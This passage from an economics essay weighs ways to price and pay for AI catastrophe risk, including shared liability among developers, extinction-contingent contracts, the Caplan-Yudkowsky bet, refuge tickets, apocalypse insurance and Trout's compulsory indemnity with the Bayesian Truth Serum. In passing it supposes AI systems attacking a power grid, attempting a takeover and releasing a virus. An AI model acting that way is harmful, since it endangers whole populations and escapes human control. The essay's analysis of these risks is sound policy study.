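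Victims would be worse off than they appear in the table, because a firm's market value is not all money it can pay out. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its listing. Most of the rest of its value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could destroy. Shareholders might lose more than a trillion dollars while victims collected a small part of that amount.

Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for copyright and similar claims. These terms do not bind third parties, such as people who lose power when an AI agent attacks a grid.

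A firm that expects the government to rescue it has even less reason to be careful. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this "charity hazard" requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry so important that the government would prop it up. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that no government can credibly promise to refuse such help.

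### Making AI firms pay for each other

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already run similar schemes, in which solvent insurers pay claims owed by failed ones.

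If five firms could each raise $80 billion, about what Anthropic raised, they would have $400 billion in total. That would cover a $50 billion loss eight times over, but only 8% of a $5 trillion one. The firms might also struggle to get the money, because AI shares tend to fall together, as they did on 5 November, and an AI catastrophe would hurt all five firms.

The firm that causes the disaster would still lose at most everything it has, so the rule gives it no new direct reason to be careful. Friedman expects the pressure to come from competitors, who would have a stake in each other's safety. They might agree on common audits and share safety tools, or set up a jointly owned insurer that charges riskier members more. This could work among a few large firms that can inspect each other's systems and are willing to be inspected. It would not affect a foreign developer outside the scheme.

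Friedman would normally make other firms pay only after the responsible firm had run out of money, so that firms don't become careless at each other's expense. He allows exceptions, for example if the bankrupt firm was close to a breakthrough in safety research.

### $5 trillion

Even by Aon's count, a $5 trillion loss is more than six times the capital of the world's reinsurers. A loss that large is conceivable. Friedman cites an estimate that the covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, although that includes a monetary value for lost lives and health.

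The US government could pay $5 trillion, which is about a year of its revenue. Congress approved nearly that much in covid relief in 2020 and 2021. At the ten-year yield of 5.07% in early December, borrowing $5 trillion would cost about $250 billion a year in interest. Few other governments could borrow so much. Even a $50 billion disaster would overwhelm a country that produces $100 billion a year.

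A government can borrow because lenders expect it to collect taxes, so its ability to borrow depends on the economy that the disaster damages. The US government now spends about $7 trillion a year. If a disaster halved the economy, revenue might fall to about $2.6 trillion. The government would then have to borrow about $4.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the shrunken economy's output, before compensating anybody. It could create the money instead, but victims would then receive dollars that bought much less.

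### The collapse of states

The collateral behind a catastrophe bond is mostly Treasury bills, which would fail if the US government collapsed. Gold in a vault would still exist, but no court could enforce a claim to it.

Some claimants might still be alive, and they would need help badly. The value of a contract on such a disaster depends on three things:

price = chance of the event × chance of being paid × value of money then

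The chance of being paid covers everything that must go right, including the buyer's own survival. The value of money at payout is *m*, the stochastic discount factor. Suppose that nearly everyone dies and the survivors consume a tenth as much as people do now. If γ is 2 and impatience is left out, a dollar's worth of food is worth 100 times as much to them as to people today.

| Chance of the event | Chance of being paid | Value of a dollar then | Price of a contract that pays $1 |
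|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100 | $5.00 |
| 5% | 1% | 100 | 5 cents |
| 50% | 0.1% | 100 | 5 cents |
| 50% | 1% | 0, because nobody accepts dollars | 0 |

The first row is the case described by economists' models of rare disasters. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish these disasters from extinction because assets in the models keep paying afterwards. The other rows are closer to what would happen after states collapsed. A price of 5 cents could mean a 5% or a 50% chance of disaster, depending on a guess about whether anyone would pay.

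### Extinction

In extinction, the last two factors are both zero. Take a contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out within ten years, and let *q* be the chance that it does. The pricing rule *p* = E(*m* × *x*) averages over two kinds of future. If humanity survives, the payoff *x* is zero. If humanity dies out, *x* is $1 million but *m* is zero, because nobody is left who could use the money. So

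price = (1 − *q*) × E(*m* if humanity survives) × 0 + *q* × 0 × $1,000,000 = 0

The price is zero whether *q* is 1% or 90%, and it would still be zero if the contract promised a trillion dollars, so we can't infer from it what anybody believes. Andrews and Farboodi point out that finance theory normally assumes that *m* is always above zero, because otherwise an investor could get a free claim that sometimes pays. A claim that pays only after everyone is dead is worthless, so Andrews and Farboodi assume only that *m* is never negative.

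A contract on extinction could still trade at a positive price because traders forgo interest while they wait, which also distorts the prices of distant AGI contracts. If a ten-year contract paid no interest on collateral, NO would be worth at most 61 cents at a yield of 5.07%, and YES could trade as high as 39 cents. That price would reflect only the interest rate, because traders who feared extinction and traders who dismissed it would both compare NO with a safe government bond, which would also become worthless if humanity went extinct.

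The same problem affects contracts on AI catastrophes in general. If there is a 4% chance of a disaster that people survive and a 6% chance of extinction, a contract that pays a dollar after either is worth about 4 cents, ignoring interest and assuming that survivors value money as people do now. It would be worth the same if there were no risk of extinction.

A payout on extinction would be worth nothing to the contract's buyer, even with unlimited collateral and an infallible court, because the buyer would be dead. Liability fails for the same reason, since nobody would be left to sue. Executives already have a personal reason to avoid extinction, and the threat of damages adds nothing to it. Better design could fix many of the other problems with these contracts. Sellers can post more collateral, lawyers can write clearer triggers, auditors can inspect developers, and governments can add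 money where private investors run out.

A contract on a warning sign, such as a failed attempt by an AI system to take over a power grid, does have value, because its buyer would be alive to collect the payout and could spend it on preventing something worse. Its price would show how likely traders thought the warning sign was, even if they disagreed completely about what would follow it.

### Abundance

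A world of limitless plenty would pass the first four tests. The seller would be rich, the courts open and the claimant alive, but the claimant would have no use for the money. If *m* is exactly zero, the calculation for extinction applies and the contract is worth nothing at any probability.

Abundance is more likely to make money nearly useless than completely useless. In that case, if a contract pays a dollar when AI makes everyone a hundred times richer, how much that dollar is worth to the holder depends on γ.

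| γ | Value of a dollar then, compared with now | Price if the chance is 1% | Price if the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 cents | 0.009 cents |
| 0.53 | 0.087 | 0.09 cents | 7.8 cents |

If γ is 2, both prices are far below a cent, so traders could hardly tell them apart. If γ is 0.53, as Chow and colleagues estimated from 89 countries, the price would show whether traders thought abundance was unlikely or almost certain, provided they agreed on γ.

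The calculation also assumes that everybody shares in the wealth, so it does not apply to displaced workers.

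## Can extinction risk be priced with money paid in advance?

A contract that pays after extinction is worthless to its buyer, but two people can still bet on extinction if one pays the other in advance. The person who expects extinction receives money now and repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, that person has already spent the money and never has to repay it.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

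The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) announced a bet of this kind after sending $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world doesn't count as ended while any biological humans live on the Earth's surface. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to an heir, provided the heir has inherited more than $200.

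At a real interest rate of 2%, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in early 2017. Caplan therefore paid $100 for a claim worth (1 − *p*) × $155, where *p* is the chance of extinction by 2030. The bet favours Caplan if *p* is below about 35% and Yudkowsky if it is above. If both of them cared only about money and could borrow and lend at 2%, the bet would show that Yudkowsky put *p* above 35% and Caplan put it below.

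The result changes a lot with the interest rate.

| Real rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow | Chance of extinction at which the bet breaks even for him |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Unsecured personal loans usually cost more than 5.5% above inflation, so someone who would otherwise take one out should accept Caplan's $100 even if they don't fear extinction. Caplan regards the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting.

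The risk of default also matters. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay if the world survived, he would break even at a 28% chance of extinction. With only $100 at stake, other motives can easily outweigh the money. Caplan has a perfect public record of winning bets, and Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's ability to win bets to save the world.

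Even a perfect version of the bet would not isolate the risk from AI. Caplan would have offered the same odds on extinction from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases. Abundance has a similar effect, since Yudkowsky could easily repay the $200 and Caplan would hardly need it.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Because the money doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is paying more than 19% a year above inflation. At a 2% discount rate, the break-even chance of extinction is about 46%. Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence of fear of extinction than Yudkowsky's, because fewer people would borrow at 19% for any other reason.

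### Large loans and early spending

Taking out a large loan is the same trade with a lender in Caplan's place. Caplan thinks people who expect AI to cause extinction would borrow massively if they took their own view seriously, and he says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. But lenders want collateral, and a person who must lock up $150 of savings to borrow $100 has less to spend than before. One person worried about AI, discussing a similar bet online, said he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

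People with savings don't need a lender, because they can stop saving. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author, hasn't paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for about ten years. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left.

Whether spending the money now makes financial sense depends on what else the person owns. At a real return of 5%, $10,000 grows to $16,289 in ten years. If a dollar will be worth as much to a survivor as it is today, spending now is better when the chance of extinction is above 39%. But a survivor who had saved too little might have to live on 30% less. With γ at 2, each dollar would then be worth about twice as much to them, and saving would be better unless the chance of extinction exceeded 70%.

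Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether shorter AI timelines had changed their habits. One replied that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Another wrote that people who expect AI to create a permanent underclass have a reason to keep their savings, so that they can stay out of it.

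Early spending does nothing for people who have no savings and cannot borrow, and it puts no pressure on AI companies.

### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests selling tickets to a shelter. He wanted something people could trade now that would keep its value until as close as possible to the end of the world. Each ticket would give its holder a place in the shelter on a particular future date, and holders could resell it. A trader who expected fear of a pandemic to grow could buy a ticket for 2035 and, if they were right, sell it at a profit in 2030 without waiting for a disaster.

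Hanson develops the plan in *Compare Refuge, Resort*. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Each shelter would have a cheap hotel, the resort, above or near it, with similar living conditions but no protection. Experts on the staff would decide when to seal the shelter, and whoever was inside would stay there.

The resort is needed because a ticket's price also depends on interest rates, general wealth and the local economy, which affect both kinds of ticket. Comparing the two prices removes most of these influences. Suppose a week at the resort costs $500. A place in the refuge that week is worth the same $500 plus

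chance of a disaster × chance of getting in × value of being inside

If the chance of a disaster that week is 0.1%, the holder has a 50% chance of getting in, and being inside is worth $1 million to them, access to the refuge adds $500 to the ticket's price. With resort tickets at $500, a refuge ticket then costs as much as two of them, or three if the chance of a disaster doubles.

The ratio of two is also consistent with a 0.2% chance of disaster and a 25% chance of getting in, so the ratio alone doesn't give the probability of disaster. Changes in the ratio are more useful if the other two factors stay roughly the same.

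Hanson is mainly interested in tickets that are valid only under some condition. One could sell refuge tickets for 2035 that are valid only if Congress has passed a certain AI law by 2030, and others that are valid only if it hasn't. If the ratio is 2 with the law and 3 without it, traders think disaster is less likely with the law. But governments often pass strict laws because they are frightened. Traders might expect Congress to pass the law only after a serious accident. The ratio would then be higher with the law, even if the law made everyone safer.

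A reader of Hanson's first post objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied in his second post that prices are useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the shelters will honour the tickets. Prices would be a misleading guide to a policy only if the policy changed that chance. A law giving the government emergency powers might do so by making confiscation more likely, which would lower the price of refuge tickets and make the law look safer than it was.

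Like other contracts, refuge tickets cannot measure the risk of a disaster that leaves no survivors. They would capture only part of the risk from an AI that released a virus, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because people in a sealed shelter might survive the virus but would still face the AI when their food ran out.

The shelter tickets protect only a few dozen people and don't make developers more careful, except through laws that ticket prices might encourage. Hanson concedes that ticket sales would not cover the costs, so somebody would have to subsidize the shelters to gain the information and improve humanity's chance of survival.

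As a cheaper alternative, MIRI's *Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Two people could bet today on whether Caplan would still offer Colbourn's terms in 2028, and both would be alive to settle. But the bet would only forecast what people believe in 2028, and they could be wrong.

### Apocalypse insurance

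Soares has also proposed that AI developers pay everyone in advance. *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, which he posted on LessWrong under the user name So8res (2023), starts from the principle that people should pay for the harm they impose on others. A factory that covers a neighbour's garden in lead dust should pay the neighbour, and someone who risks causing more damage than they can pay for should carry insurance. But an insurer would sell cover against the end of the world for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore wants developers to pay each person now for putting their life at risk.

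The payments would be enormous unless the risk was tiny. American regulators value a small reduction in the risk of death at roughly $10 million per life saved, or about $10 per person for a one-in-a-million risk. At that rate, a developer would owe Americans alone the following sums.

| Chance that a new AI system kills everyone | Payment to each American | Total for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
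| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $34 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in 20 | $500,000 | $170 trillion |

The $81 billion Anthropic raised in its listing would pay for a risk of about one in 42,000. Anyone who believes the risk is one in twenty should expect the scheme to work as a ban. The last row probably understates the payment, because people ask for much more money per unit of risk when the risk is large. Some would refuse a one-in-twenty chance of death at any price.

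One reader of the post calculated a much smaller sum, using superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100. Multiplying that chance by twenty years of world output and spreading the result over 77 years gives about $100 billion a year for all developers together, or $12 a year for each person on Earth. The reader pointed out that this leaves out the value of human lives.

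Both calculations begin with a probability, and the scheme provides no way to estimate one. Soares mentions large prediction markets as a possible source, but they cannot price extinction. A regulator would have to choose the number, and developers would dispute it.

Soares would also let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI creates. Another objection is that a company planning to keep 10% of all future wealth could offer to keep 9% instead. This might be a fair trade in theory, but it would cost the company nothing today, so the company would take the same risks as before.

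If a government collected the money in cash, the scheme would deter developers far more than a catastrophe bond's surcharge of a few million dollars a year. It would also compensate everyone while they were still alive to use the money. Soares doubts that the world could organize it and instead supports an internationally enforced halt to AI development.

### Trout's compulsory indemnity

Under the AI Disaster Insurance Program that Cristian Trout proposed in 2024, any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power must pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government covers the damage if a disaster follows. A government agency estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts estimate its probability in a regular survey. If a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, the fee for that risk is $250 million.

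Trout wants the fee to follow the risk because indemnity fees in the American nuclear scheme depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to reduce the risk in any other way. Trout's sample question has a similar flaw, since it is about how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. To reward precautions, the survey would also have to cover each developer's safety practices.

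Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the catastrophe-bond proposal, has suggested charging developers through the courts instead. If an AI accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $50 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $5 billion in punitive damages. Trout objects that juries would be guessing at such probabilities, that the punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that companies might respond by hiring better lawyers.

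### The Bayesian Truth Serum

A developer that takes part in Trout's survey can save money by understating the risk. To discourage this, Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score of an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

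The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The full method also scores the predictions, so that people make them carefully.

Honest answers earn more because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives the example of a survey on tax cheating, in which cheats think cheating is more common than honest taxpayers think it is.

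Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a planned AI system has at least a 1% chance of killing a million people. Experts who think so expect 50% of the group to say yes. Experts who don't think so expect only 20% to say yes. All of them know about this difference, and each expects the others to answer honestly.

| Expert's real opinion | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
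|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| No | −0.18 | +0.09 |

A worried expert expects half the group to say yes, but knows that the other half will predict only 20%. The average prediction should be about 32%, so "yes" should turn out more common than predicted. An unworried expert expects 20% to say yes and the average prediction to be 24%, so "yes" should turn out less common than predicted. Each expert does best by answering truthfully. If 40 of the 100 say yes, the average prediction is 29%, and the worried experts score +0.33 while the others score −0.10.

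The payment for honest answers has to exceed what a developer gains by lying. If a false "no" would cut a worried developer's fee by $5 million but score 0.7 points less than an honest answer, each point must be worth over $7 million. Trout's alternative is for the government to calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's own answer. A lie would then help only the developer's competitors. Developers could still agree to lie for one another, so Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ensure that most respondents were independent experts.

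In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognized. The researchers had invented 24 of them. People who could win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than a control group did, even when they also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know. That is encouraging, but claiming to recognize all 24 invented items would have earned them only $2.40. Lehmann (2024) reviewed research on such methods and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

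The method also assumes that respondents begin with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since, which describes AI experts poorly. It works only if respondents are unsure what the others think. If everyone had just read a published survey in which 40% of experts said yes, everyone would predict 40%, neither answer would be surprisingly common, and honest answers would earn nothing. Trout would forbid participants from running their own surveys shortly beforehand, but outside organizations already publish surveys of AI experts.

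Hanson points out in *Surprising Popularity* that the method, unlike a prediction market, doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later. That makes it suitable for extinction risk, since the government can pay the experts straight away. But the method rewards sincere answers, and sincere experts can all be wrong. In *Cristian Trout*, a project description for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Trout still says the critical challenge for a government backstop is predicting losses well enough to price them.

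Mispricing the risk could make the scheme harmful. If the experts put a 1% risk at 0.1%, developers would pay a tenth of the proper fee and the government would bear the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that badly designed programmes create severe moral hazard, and recommends making developers buy a large amount of private cover for specific catastrophes. They would not be allowed to buy it from an insurer they own, because they would then still bear the risk.

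Trout's programme would pay for damage from a disaster that people survived. It could pay nothing after extinction, so the part of the fee that covers extinction is really a tax. The people at risk would not receive this money. Trout would spend part of it on safety research, with a matching formula that favours projects supported by several developers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.
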